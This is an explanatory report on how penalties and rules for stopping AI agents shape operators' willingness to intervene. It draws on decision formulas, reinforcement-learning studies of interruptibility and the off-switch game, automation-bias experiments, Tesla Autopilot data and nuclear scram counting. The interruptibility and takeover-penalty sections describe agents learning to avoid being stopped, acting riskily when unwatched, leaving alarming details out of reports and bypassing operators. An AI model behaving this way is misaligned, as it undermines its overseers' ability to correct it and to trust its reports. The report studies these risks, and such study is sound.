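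Penalising only unneeded stops would lower the operator's threshold slightly, from 7% to 6.7%. Her expected penalty would fall from *k* to (1 − *p*)*k*, making the threshold (*αc* + *k*)/(*βH* + *k*). The change is small because nearly every stop is unneeded when harm is unlikely, so an exemption for justified stops seldom applies.

The same half-hour report raises the operator's threshold much more when the harm falls on other people. If the files belong to customers and she bears only a hundredth of their loss, her threshold is 20% without the report and 70% with it. The report adds *k*/(*βH*) to the threshold, so each minute of paperwork raises it more when her stake in the harm is smaller.

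### Offsetting a penalty, and when a penalty helps

A company that wants to keep the report could offset its effect by also punishing failures to stop. Suppose it imposes a sanction worth 25 hours of her time, about three days of leave, if harm follows after she could have stopped the agent and didn't. Continuing now puts 10 + 25 = 35 hours at risk, and her threshold returns to 0.7/35 = 2%. When α and β are equal, the sanction that exactly offsets a penalty is *kH*/*c* times the penalty, or 50 times in this example.

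That multiple is the weakness of the idea. If the company traces only half of the failures back to an operator, the sanction has to be 50 hours. For a more serious harm, it might have to be larger than any sanction an employer can impose. A heavy sanction also gives operators a reason to hide what they noticed and when. Cutting the report to two minutes would be easier than imposing such a sanction.

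Sometimes a penalty makes decisions better. Suppose colleagues on the next shift do all the work that a stop creates, so α = 0. Stopping is then free to the operator, her threshold is zero, and she will stop the agent on any suspicion at all. A penalty of *k* = 0.2, such as a 12-minute form, raises her threshold to 0.2/10, which is the 2% that the company wants. The penalty that gives the right threshold is

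$$k = (\beta - \alpha)c$$

The best penalty for stopping is zero when the operator bears equal shares of the cost of stopping and of the harm. If her share of the cost is larger, the best penalty is negative, so the company should give her a credit for each stop. If she bears half the cost (α = 0.5) and a tenth of the harm (β = 0.1), her threshold for stopping is 10% without any rule, and a credit of 0.8 hours per stop lowers it to 2%.

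To judge whether a penalty is too high, a company has to know the size of the penalty, who does the work after a stop, and who suffers if nobody stops the agent.

### Rules that end the run

Under a termination rule, the penalty depends on when the operator intervenes. Suppose the agent's run lasts 60 minutes and earns her 0.1 hours of credit per minute, or 6 hours in total. If she stops it, she keeps the credit she has earned and loses the rest. At minute 10 she would lose 5 hours, so her threshold is (0.2 + 5)/10 = 52%. By minute 50 she would lose only 1 hour, and her threshold falls to (0.2 + 1)/10 = 12%.

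She might also expect the harm itself to end the run, in which case she would lose the remaining credit either way. At minute 10, the amount at risk from continuing rises from 10 to 15, and the threshold falls to 5.2/15, or 35%. At minute 50, the threshold is 1.2/11, or 11%. A somewhat lower probability of harm therefore justifies stopping an agent when the harm would end its run than when the agent could quietly harm outsiders and still finish.

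Other termination rules produce different patterns, including the reverse one.

| What a stop takes from the operator | Threshold at minute 10 | Threshold at minute 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for the remaining minutes | 52% | 12% |
| The same, when the harm would also end the run | 35% | 11% |
| The work done so far, which she has to repeat | 12% | 52% |
| All the credit, with no second attempt | 62% | 62% |

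The earlier case of the operator six hours into a seven-hour run belongs in the third row. An organisation that wants to know when its operators are most reluctant to stop a run should first check which row matches its rule.

Whether these thresholds are too high depends on whether stopping a run destroys anything that people other than the operator value. In the example it doesn't, because the rule only takes credit away from the operator. Suppose instead that an interrupted run is useless to the company as well, and that the company loses an extra 50 hours, including the operator's 5, if she stops at minute 10. Then *c* is 52, the best threshold is also 52%, and the operator is right to wait. Frequent saving or partial credit would lower both thresholds.

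### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that stopping always prevents the harm. If it does so only half the time, the best threshold doubles to 4%. Summer Yue's commands to her email agent had no effect, so her choice of threshold could not have mattered. The formula also assumes that *c* is a modest, known cost, which it isn't for an aircraft in flight.

Often the operator has a milder option than a full stop. A ten-second pause to read a command might lose the company 0.1 hours in all. With equal shares, the threshold for pausing is then 0.1%, if the pause is enough for her to catch the problem. The half-hour report raises that to 5.1%. The report multiplies the threshold by 3.5 for a full stop and by 51 for a pause. A flat penalty per intervention therefore most strongly discourages the small, early interventions that an organisation should want most.

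The formula also assumes that the operator must decide now and will learn nothing by waiting. Suppose that a minute's checking would settle the matter, and that if the harm is coming at all, there is a probability *q* that it strikes during that minute. She should check first as long as

$$p\,[\,qH + (1-q)c\,] < c$$

If the chance that the harm happens before the operator finishes checking (*q*) is 10%, the best threshold for stopping immediately is 17%, compared with 2% when checking isn't possible. A short wait may therefore be a sensible way to find out more, and not hesitation. The penalty still distorts the decision, because having to write the half-hour report raises the threshold from 17% to 43%. In the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, *q* was practically 1, so checking had no value.

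The analysis also assumes that the operator has a reasonable estimate of *p* and weighs a lost job as calmly as a lost half hour. Experiments show that people who supervise machines often lack such an estimate. An operator who fears dismissal may give it far more weight than the expected loss justifies, and one who doesn't believe the rule will be enforced may give it none. If several people watch the same agent, each may wait for another to incur the penalty.

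Finally, *k* may depend on what happened before. If the fourth stop in a month triggers a review, the penalty for the third stop is more than its paperwork because it brings the review closer.

### When one error makes another more likely

The operator's estimate of *p* should also depend on recent errors. A coding agent that misreads a test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing output then misleads it further. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control*, build this into a model of when to take over from an agent and when to hand the work back. Leaving aside their distinction between mistaken claims and mistaken actions, the rate of incidents at time *t* is

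$$\lambda(t) = \mu + (1-e)\sum_{t_i<t}\phi(t-t_i)$$

Here μ is a background rate, and each past incident at time *t*ᵢ adds an amount φ that fades with time. This is called a Hawkes process. Checking effort *e*, between 0 and 1, reduces the effect of past incidents but not the background rate.

To see whether history helps to predict errors, the researchers analysed recorded sessions of coding agents in five software projects. On 78 sessions held back for testing, the version of the model with memory predicted the timing of errors better than the one without it. The gain was 10.0 in log likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, with a 90% interval from 3.0 to 17.6. The evidence is thin because only eight of the 78 sessions contained more than one error, the researchers had already explored the data, and the gain in timing on an earlier, smaller test set was 1.9, with an interval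 that included zero. A second dataset, with 270 failures in 9,017 decisions by agents, also suggested that history helps. An operator who has just seen one odd command probably has some reason to be more suspicious of the next.

The takeover results come from a simulation in which control passes between an autonomous AI and an AI-assisted human, who is more reliable but more expensive. A program learns how hard to check and how urgently to seek a handover, which happens after a random wait that is shorter when the urgency is higher. Yan and colleagues score each run on the quality of the project minus the costs of operation, risk and handovers. Runs that began under AI control scored −93.6 with the learned policy and −98.1 when the AI kept control throughout. Runs that began under human control scored −94.7 with the learned policy and −96.0 when the human never handed over.

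The learned policy used the human much more when errors triggered further errors more strongly. In runs that began with the AI in control, tripling the strength of this effect raised the human's share of the time from 0.9% to 74%. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level cut that share from 76% to 14%, and average incidents per run rose from 5.1 to 6.2. The background rate alone produces about 4.8 incidents per run, which human control cannot prevent. Incidents above that level rose about fivefold.

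The simulation also penalizes every handover, in either direction. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.4 had different effects depending on who started in control.

| Average per run | AI starts, fee 0.1 | AI starts, fee 0.4 | Human starts, fee 0.1 | Human starts, fee 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handovers | 1.34 | 0.91 | 1.92 | 0.66 |
| Time under human control | 45% | 43% | 58% | 82% |
| Incidents | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.31 | 5.09 |

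The penalty on handovers kept whoever was already in control there for longer. When the AI started, this led to slightly less human control and slightly more incidents, as expected when intervention is penalized. When the human started, the penalty mostly discouraged handing the work back to the AI, and incidents fell. Handovers didn't fall steadily as the penalty rose, since the middle penalty of 0.2 produced slightly more of them than the lowest one, and the researchers trained only one policy for each setting.

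An intervention penalty applies only when an operator takes over from the AI system, not when she hands control back. If an executive must approve every restart, handing control back also becomes harder, and the operator will weigh both the penalty and the approval rule before she takes over.

The simulation can't show how long a real person would hesitate. It assumes that the supervisor sees every incident as it happens. Yan and colleagues also exclude emergency stops, which they say may need an immediate override outside their mechanism.

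### A machine that pays to intervene

Researchers have also studied the reverse problem, in which a machine decides when to override a person. In shared autonomy, a human and an assisting program control something together. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, trained assistants with programs standing in for the humans, and penalized an assistant each time it replaced the simulated human's action with its own. The aim was to leave people in control as much as possible, for example when someone with a disability plays a video game.

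In their simplest test, a player crosses a grid towards a goal worth 10 points and loses 10 for stepping into water. The player follows a poor fixed route and sometimes slips sideways. The researchers trained six assistants, with penalties from 0 to 3 points per intervention. With no penalty, the assistant corrected moves away from the goal as well as moves into water. As the penalty rose, it intervened in fewer cells, and at the highest penalties it acted only when the player was about to step into the water.

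This follows from the threshold formula. A correction is worth 3 points at the water's edge, where it prevents an almost certain loss of 10, but not several steps away, where the loss may never happen. Waiting until the edge was reasonable in this grid because the assistant's action replaced the player's within the same step. If the correction had taken two steps to have an effect, the last-moment interventions would all have been too late.

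In more complicated games, a moderate penalty reduced performance only slightly. On the first level of Super Mario Bros., an assistant with a penalty came close to the best possible score while replacing only 21% of the player's actions. In Lunar Lander, the assistant intervened more often when the spacecraft was falling fast or tilting steeply. A very large penalty, however, limits what the assistant can achieve.

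Tan and colleagues also tried giving the assistant a fixed number of interventions per game, after which it had to accept whatever the player did. This worked extremely badly with a simulated player who repeated its previous action 80% of the time, because those games lasted much longer and needed more corrections. A workplace that allowed each operator ten stops per shift would have the same problem on a long or difficult shift.

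The assistants had no fear of embarrassment and optimised exactly the score they were given. Their behaviour shows that a penalty is enough to make even a tireless supervisor intervene late, but it isn't evidence of how strongly people respond to one.

### Penalising the agent for being stopped

When engineers train an agent by reinforcement learning, they can penalize the agent, instead of the operator, each time the operator takes over. A takeover shows the engineers that something was wrong, often before a crash makes it obvious.

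Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to turn left across traffic and to keep its place in a traffic jam. They subtracted 10 points when a human took over, the same as for a collision. They applied this penalty only when the takeover began, because everything after that resulted from the human's driving. The penalty is meant to teach the car to avoid situations that alarm a supervisor, so that the supervisor has less to do. To make their comparisons repeatable, the researchers used a program that imitated human drivers instead of using real people.

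The method relies on people taking over when, and only when, the car drives badly. This matters even more in Huang, Sheng and colleagues' *HAIM-DRL* (2024), another method for training automated cars, because the human's takeovers replace a hand-written score for good driving. HAIM-DRL treats a takeover as a sign of dissatisfaction and the absence of one as approval. It also trains the car to reduce takeovers, to save the human effort. Huang and colleagues assume an expert who rarely fails to take over when the car's action is unsafe.

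Penalising the operator for intervening would undermine that assumption. If paperwork raises her threshold from 2% to 7%, the training method will record every situation between those two levels as one she approved of. The agent will then learn to enter those situations more often, so her hesitation will affect later runs as well as the current one.

Another risk of penalising the agent is that it can learn to avoid takeovers without becoming safer. Suppose takeovers and crashes each carry the 10-point penalty, and one manoeuvre is harmless but looks so alarming that a supervisor takes over half the time. The agent loses 5 points on average. Another manoeuvre looks smooth and never provokes a takeover, but causes a crash one time in 20. The agent loses only half a point on average, so it will learn to prefer the second manoeuvre. Wu's car controlled only a pedal or a steering wheel and could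 not disable its supervisor's controls. An office agent with access to its own logs and schedule would have more options. It could learn to do risky work when nobody was watching, or to leave alarming details out of its progress reports.

In *PARENTING*, Frye and Feige (2019) use "unsafe interruptibility" to describe an agent learning to avoid human interruptions that get in the way of its reward. In the related "absent supervisor" problem, an agent learns to behave differently depending on whether its supervisor is there. To address both problems, they train the agent directly on what a human prefers instead of on a specified reward. In unfamiliar places, the agent stops and asks the human to choose between two actions. At the standard setting, it always asks the first time, half the time after one earlier question in the same surroundings, and a quarter of the time after two. Frye and Feige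 report that this solved both problems in small grid worlds, but they replaced the human with a program that gave perfect answers, which is an easier test than an operator who is tired of prompts.

### Training an agent to be indifferent to interruptions

Even without a penalty, an agent may learn to avoid being stopped because an interrupted run earns less reward. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked how to prevent this, concerned that an agent might eventually learn to disable its stop button. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't teach it to prevent them or to seek them. In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) described the work as a new approach to corrigibility, the problem of building an agent that lets people correct it.

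Their solution depends on how the agent learns from what happens next. Two standard methods, Sarsa and Q-learning, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward *r* plus the value of the situation *s′* that follows:

$$\text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma\,\max_a Q(s',a)$$

The factor γ discounts later rewards. Sarsa uses the action *a′* that the agent took next, even if a human forced that action, while Q-learning uses the best action the agent could have taken.

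Suppose a delivery robot can take a short corridor and earn 10 points or a long one and earn 8. Half the time, the operator stops the robot in the short corridor and sends it back with nothing. Without discounting, Sarsa values the short corridor at 5, so the robot learns to avoid the operator by taking the long one. Q-learning still values the short corridor at 10, because the robot could have earned 10 there if nobody had stopped it. The robot keeps taking the short corridor, and the operator keeps stopping it when he or she thinks it necessary.

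Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa is easy to modify so that it is too. They extended the result to an idealised agent, too powerful for any computer to run, in deterministic environments. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the idea more plainly as updating the agent after an interruption roughly as if it had received the reward it expected.

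A takeover penalty can undo this. If the engineers subtract 10 points from the robot's step into the short corridor whenever the operator intervenes there, that step loses 5 points on average, and Q-learning values the route at 10 − 5 = 5. The robot now takes the long corridor, which is what the engineers want if the short one is dangerous. But the learning method can't distinguish a dangerous place from a place where the operator intervenes, because both appear as the same loss of points. Engineers have to choose how much the agent should learn from being stopped, and if it learns nothing, the operator will have to stop it again.

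Safe interruptibility makes an agent indifferent to its stop button. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the agent has a reason to leave the button working. The agent is unsure whether an action is good for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the agent waits and the human knows which case it is, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The agent gains by deferring because her decision gives it information it lacks.

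A penalty for being stopped reduces that gain. If the agent loses *m* points whenever the human blocks it, waiting is worth 8 − 0.2*m*, which exceeds the value of acting only if *m* is below 20. Once the penalty is as large as the agent's loss from the harm, the agent has no reason to defer. In the driving simulation by Wu and colleagues, the takeover penalty equaled the collision penalty, though a car could still earn points for finishing after a takeover.

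The operator's errors also affect the value of waiting. If she sometimes fails to block a bad action, waiting becomes less valuable but never worse than acting at once, since at worst she lets everything through. But if she blocks good actions, waiting can become the worse choice, and in this example it does once she blocks more than half of them. An operator who blocks too readily could therefore give the agent a reason to bypass her.

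The argument only works for an agent that is uncertain and cares about what the human wants. If the agent becomes sure that the action is worth 10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, so it will go ahead without her if waiting reduces that value even slightly.

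## What experiments show about people who supervise machines

According to the threshold formula, an operator will wait longer to stop an agent when stopping it is more burdensome for her. To test this, researchers would have to put people in charge of a running agent, add a burden to stopping it for a random half of them, and compare how long the two halves took to act on the same fault. We know of no such experiment with AI systems, though one may exist. The closest experiments either vary the burden of an override and record only whether people made one, or measure delay without adding any burden.

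### Experiments that make an override more expensive

The closest experiment, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), made rejecting an AI's answer slightly more work for some participants. It showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong. Half the workers, chosen at random, had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the other half only had to mark it as wrong.

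The workers who had to type rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On the seven tables that counted towards the results, 68% of their judgments were right, against 66% in the other group, but this difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis.

A higher intervention threshold would produce this pattern. The extra work hardly changed how well people told correct figures from wrong ones, but they seem to have wanted more evidence before rejecting a figure. Some may also have looked for the correct value, found that the AI's figure was right, and changed their minds. Accuracy stayed the same because both kinds of error counted equally. If accepting a wrong figure had been 50 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, as in the earlier example of the deleted files, the group that had to type would have done worse.

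Beck and colleagues also offered half the workers a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference. It may have been too small, but some errors were also very hard to recognise, which a bonus wouldn't change. Workers caught 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of those that broke the reporting rules. Workers who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, and these attitudes predicted performance better than age or sex did. A company that compares two teams under different override rules could therefore mistake a difference in attitudes for an effect of the rules, unless it assigns the rules at random.

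The experiment can't show whether the extra work delayed anyone, because the workers had no deadline and nothing got worse while they thought. It is also unclear how far the result applies to trained operators. The crowdworkers earned a fixed fee, so extra typing lowered their hourly pay, and they had no stake in the emissions data. A salaried employee might mind the typing less but worry more about her manager's reaction. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI recommendation meant more paperwork.

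They suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct them. For an agent, the operator could press stop and a colleague could write the report. In the earlier example, this would lower her threshold from 7% back to 2%.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA on five studies with students, Skitka varied a more serious risk, though only a hypothetical one. She asked 69 students to imagine driving home late at night when the car's computer and its gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. Each student chose 18 times between stopping and driving on, with different figures for how reliable the computer and the gauges were. In a safe neighbourhood, the students leaned towards stopping even when the warning came from the less reliable source. In a dangerous neighbourhood, this preference disappeared.

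Another 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear reactor, where an emergency shutdown could cut off electricity to thousands of people for hours. Judging by Skitka's averages, they chose to shut it down about two-thirds of the time, even though the evidence for and against a shutdown was balanced across the choices. The preference was stronger when overheating could release radioactivity.

The car scenario fits the formula, since people were less willing to stop when they faced a personal penalty for it. But when the penalty was low, the students were more willing to stop than the evidence justified, so a small penalty might have improved their decisions. The students were only ticking a box, which left nobody stranded or without power, so a real shift supervisor might be much more reluctant to shut down a reactor.

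Requiring a supervisor's approval also makes overrides harder. Staff at one child maltreatment hotline sometimes needed approval to override an algorithm's risk score, but they were still less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. Nobody varied the approval rule at random, so it isn't clear how many more wrong scores staff would have overridden without it.

Making overrides easier doesn't always improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A uniform penalty for overriding would discourage the judges who do worse, but also those who improve on the algorithm. The study covers single decisions made before any harm has begun, which are quite different from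 stopping an agent midway through a task.

### Being answerable for accuracy or for intervening

Managers often hope that operators will supervise more carefully if they are held accountable for the results. Skitka and her colleagues did much of the research on this, starting by measuring how badly people supervise automation when nothing special is at stake.

In one of the experiments for NASA, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target, watched four gauges and reported their position at certain points. Half had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the researchers had told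 them that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more of these errors. In another experiment with 144 students, pairs missed as many events as people working alone, and instructing students to verify the aid's directions made no significant difference. Explaining automation bias to students reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they still missed just as many unannounced events.

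Making people accountable seems to work better, at least with students. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried it as a remedy with two groups of people in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) later found that students made fewer errors of this kind when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

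The result was weaker with professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulated cockpit with computerised displays and found that making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. In a later analysis of the data, pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they worked did better. The researchers had not assigned that feeling at random, so it may just have been a sign of a careful pilot. Pilots also answer for their performance every day, so an experimenter's instruction probably adds little. The same may be true of trained operators in other industries.

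In the experiments where accountability helped, people were accountable for accuracy, so missed problems counted against them as well as unnecessary responses. An operator who has to justify every stop is accountable only for stopping, not for failing to stop. Suppose an operator loses one point for wrongly overriding the machine and one point for wrongly accepting its output. She should override when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds 50%. If her manager raises both losses to two points, her threshold stays at 50%, but she has more reason to check. If the manager raises only the loss for a wrong override to two points, she will wait until the chance exceeds 67%.

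*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), a theoretical paper, models this second situation. Its decision-maker suffers an extra loss when she goes against the algorithm's advice and the decision turns out badly, so she follows the advice too often. The paper proposes that the algorithm withhold its advice when its predictions are least certain. The nearest equivalent for an agent would be to pause, since an operator may well take its continued activity as a sign that all is well.

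The accountability experiments therefore give some support to reviewing a sample of all the operator's decisions, including the times she let the agent continue, but they don't support reviewing every stop.

### How long people take when nobody penalises them

Research on automated cars comes closest to measuring delay directly. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues at San José State University (*Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019) put 40 people in a simulated car that drove itself around a 7.6-mile track. At some point the automation switched off, with a sound and a symbol on the central console, and the driver had to take over. The researchers recorded when each driver first steered, braked or accelerated, and how far the car then drifted from the centre of the lane.

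In 69% of cases, the car left its lane unintentionally. The largest drift averaged 3 feet at 55 miles per hour and 6.5 feet at 65. Half the drivers said they hadn't seen the symbol. When they took over, 78% steered and accelerated instead of braking. Drivers older than 55 did best. Performance didn't get steadily worse the longer the automation had been on, but a modest effect would be easy to miss with only 40 people.

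These drivers did not have to decide whether to intervene, because the car told them to take over. The study measures the time drivers took to notice, act and regain control. An operator who has to judge for herself whether something is wrong will need extra time.

The study also gives a reason not to rely on asking operators afterwards whether they intervened in time. All but one of the drivers described their takeover as successful, and 32% of those who had first accelerated and steered remembered braking. Because operators may sincerely misremember what they did, an organisation that wants to know whether its rules cause hesitation should look at timestamped logs.

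In a test-track experiment with Volvo cars (Victor et al., 2018), drivers had to decide for themselves whether to intervene. They supervised a highly reliable automated car for about 30 minutes, and then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object even though they were looking at it. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who hit the object seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

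No rule discouraged these drivers from braking. They failed after looking at the danger but before acting, which is also when fear of a penalty would make someone hesitate. A company whose operators failed as often therefore could not assume that its reporting rules were the cause.

It is hard to say how these results apply to trained operators. Professionals can practise takeovers until they respond almost automatically, which ordinary drivers rarely do. But most of the drivers took over a task they already did regularly, whereas a clerk who takes over from a payment agent may not have paid suppliers by hand for a year. Participants in a simulator or on a test track also know that the researchers won't let them come to serious harm, which could make them slower or more relaxed about acting.

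### A sanction for failing to supervise

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises, and it penalizes drivers who supervise too little. If the steering wheel's sensors detect no input, the car displays a reminder. If the driver doesn't respond, the reminders become louder and more insistent. Eventually the car slows down and locks the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip.

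*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 drivers who had never used a system like Tesla's Autopilot. Each had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Cameras recorded their hands, their eyes and what else they were doing over 12,161 miles of driving with Autopilot on.

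| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders that stopped at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Reminders that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |
| Average time to put a hand back on the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

The drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the reminders escalated. They received fewer escalated reminders but more initial ones. Around those initial reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth, and they looked away from the road more. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended.

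If an organisation reviews operators once they have stopped an agent a certain number of times, operators may learn to stay just below that number. The number of stops would then depend more on the rule than on how the agent behaved.

Autopilot's sensors measured force on the steering wheel, which is only a rough sign of attention. In 52% of the first-stage cases where the researchers could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already touching the wheel when the reminder began. Drivers ended 126 reminders by nudging the wheel with a knee or another body part. If a company required its operators to click every few minutes to prove they were watching an agent, they would probably often click without paying attention.

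The study had no comparison group without lockouts, and the drivers were also getting used to a new car. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts could be largely due to that one person. Twelve of the 14 drivers were men. Professional operators might adapt differently, especially if a manager can see their records.

The sanction is also the reverse of an intervention penalty, because a Tesla driver who takes control early avoids the lockout, while an operator who stops an agent early is penalized. The study shows that how people supervise can change within a few weeks after a sanction, but not that a penalty for stopping would make them wait.

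### People who oversee language-model agents

Recent experiments with language-model agents mostly examine whether people notice errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced a silent defect, meaning an error with no obvious sign. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze, confidence and physiological signals. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it. In an earlier study of 12 people, users accepted plausible work without examining it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

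An intervention penalty matters most when an operator suspects a problem but isn't sure, and an experiment that uses only silent defects and visible failures will rarely produce that doubt. Experienced programmers who know the codebase might have such doubts more often than people seeing it for the first time in a laboratory, so a penalty could affect the programmers more.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also focuses on how people find and define errors, in this case errors made by agents that operate a computer through its screen. People have to find an error before they can react to it, so better displays of the agent's work could speed up interventions without changing the rules.

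An operator may also reasonably wait because the agent might correct itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) presents 1,259 records of agents browsing the web, editing documents and spreadsheets, and working across several applications. It marks 1,403 errors and notes when each began, when the agent visibly recognised it, and whether the agent recovered. The agents ran on models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so their recovery rates may be out of date. Nobody supervised these runs for the study, so the records don't show how long people wait before intervening.

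Records like these could still be used for the missing experiment. Researchers could replay them as if they were live, ask a random half of the participants to write a reason after every stop, and measure the time from the start of each error to the stop. The researchers would also know which errors the agent later corrected by itself. They would have to include participants who never stopped the agent in the analysis. Otherwise, if having to write a reason discouraged the slowest people from stopping the agent, the average stop would look faster.

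Such an experiment would need more people than most of the studies on agents have had. Suppose stopping times have a standard deviation of 20 seconds and the written reason adds 5 seconds on average. With one fault per person, researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer people would be enough if each dealt with many faults, but after the first few they would expect more, whereas a real operator may go months without one.

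Volunteers also can't lose their jobs for stopping a machine unnecessarily. An organisation could test the effect of requiring written reasons under more realistic conditions by waiving the requirement for some randomly chosen teams and comparing their logs with those of the other teams.

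## What nuclear plants, airlines and other industries learned from counting stops

For decades, nuclear plants and airlines have recorded how often people stop something that is going wrong. Unlike most of the experiments, these records cover trained professionals with real jobs to lose, though they don't show how quickly an operator would stop an AI agent. US regulators count emergency reactor shutdowns, and people in the industry warned that the count might make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down. Airlines tell pilots to abandon any landing that doesn't meet set criteria and rarely reprimand them for doing so, yet pilots nearly always continue landings that fail the criteria.

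### How regulators count reactor shutdowns

A scram is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear reactor. The plant's protection system can trigger one automatically, or a control room operator can trigger one by hand. In April 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a new oversight process in which plant owners report performance indicators and the NRC compares each one with fixed thresholds. One indicator is the number of unplanned scrams, manual and automatic, per 7,000 critical hours. A critical hour is an hour in which the reactor sustains a chain reaction.

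NRC's *RIS 00-021* (2000), a notice to plant owners, gives the calculation for a proposed replacement that kept the same kind of rate:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{unplanned shutdowns in the last four quarters}}{\text{critical hours in the last four quarters}} \times 7{,}000$$

The NRC chose 7,000 hours because a reactor that is available about 80% of the time runs for roughly that long in a year. Two unplanned shutdowns in 7,000 hours give a reactor a score of 2, while two in 3,500 hours give it a score of 4. The NRC doesn't calculate a score for reactors with fewer than 2,400 critical hours, because a single shutdown could then misleadingly take a plant over the first threshold. One shutdown in 2,400 hours gives a score of 2.9, so the threshold appears to be about 3.

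The effect of one more scram on a plant's rating therefore depends on how many the plant has already had. The first in a year makes little difference. After two or three, another could take the plant over the threshold, and that scram would count for four quarters. If the indicator makes anyone hesitate to scram, the effect should be strongest at plants with several recent scrams, which may also be the plants with the most problems. But the NRC rates the plant, not the individual operator, so any pressure on her would have to come from her managers.

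In March 2000, a few days before the new process began, senior managers from the NRC and the industry met to discuss the indicator. Some industry representatives objected to counting manual scrams. They said it could send the wrong message to managers and operators and lead them to make less cautious decisions during an event that called for a manual scram.

Counting both manual and automatic scrams limits the incentive to delay a manual one. An operator who expects an automatic scram gains nothing by waiting, because it counts the same. She gains only if the trouble might pass without any scram. Counting only automatic scrams would remove that reason to wait, but it would also let a plant improve its score by having operators scram the reactor just before the automatic system did. The NRC would then know less about how often things go wrong.

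### A six-month trial of a different count

The industry proposed to count "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead of scrams. The definition covered any unplanned shutdown in response to abnormal conditions, by whatever means, that took the reactor from criticality to a shutdown state within 15 minutes. Manual and automatic shutdowns both counted. The owners of 21 reactors volunteered to report data under the new definition for six months from October 2000.

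The plants reported the same eight scrams under both indicators. NRC staff also reviewed the 92 scrams that the whole industry reported in 2000 and found 13, about 14%, that owners would probably not have reported under the new definition. A simple clarification would have made six of these reportable, but the working group of NRC and industry staff found no simple, effective one for the other seven. NRC (2002) concluded that the replacement did not resolve the concern that operators might avoid manual scrams, and that it would probably increase the potential for unintended consequences. The agency kept the existing indicator.

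The 15-minute limit may have been part of the problem, although the NRC doesn't say so. A shutdown that took 16 minutes would not have been counted, so an indicator meant to remove a reason for waiting could have given operators a reason to shut down slowly.

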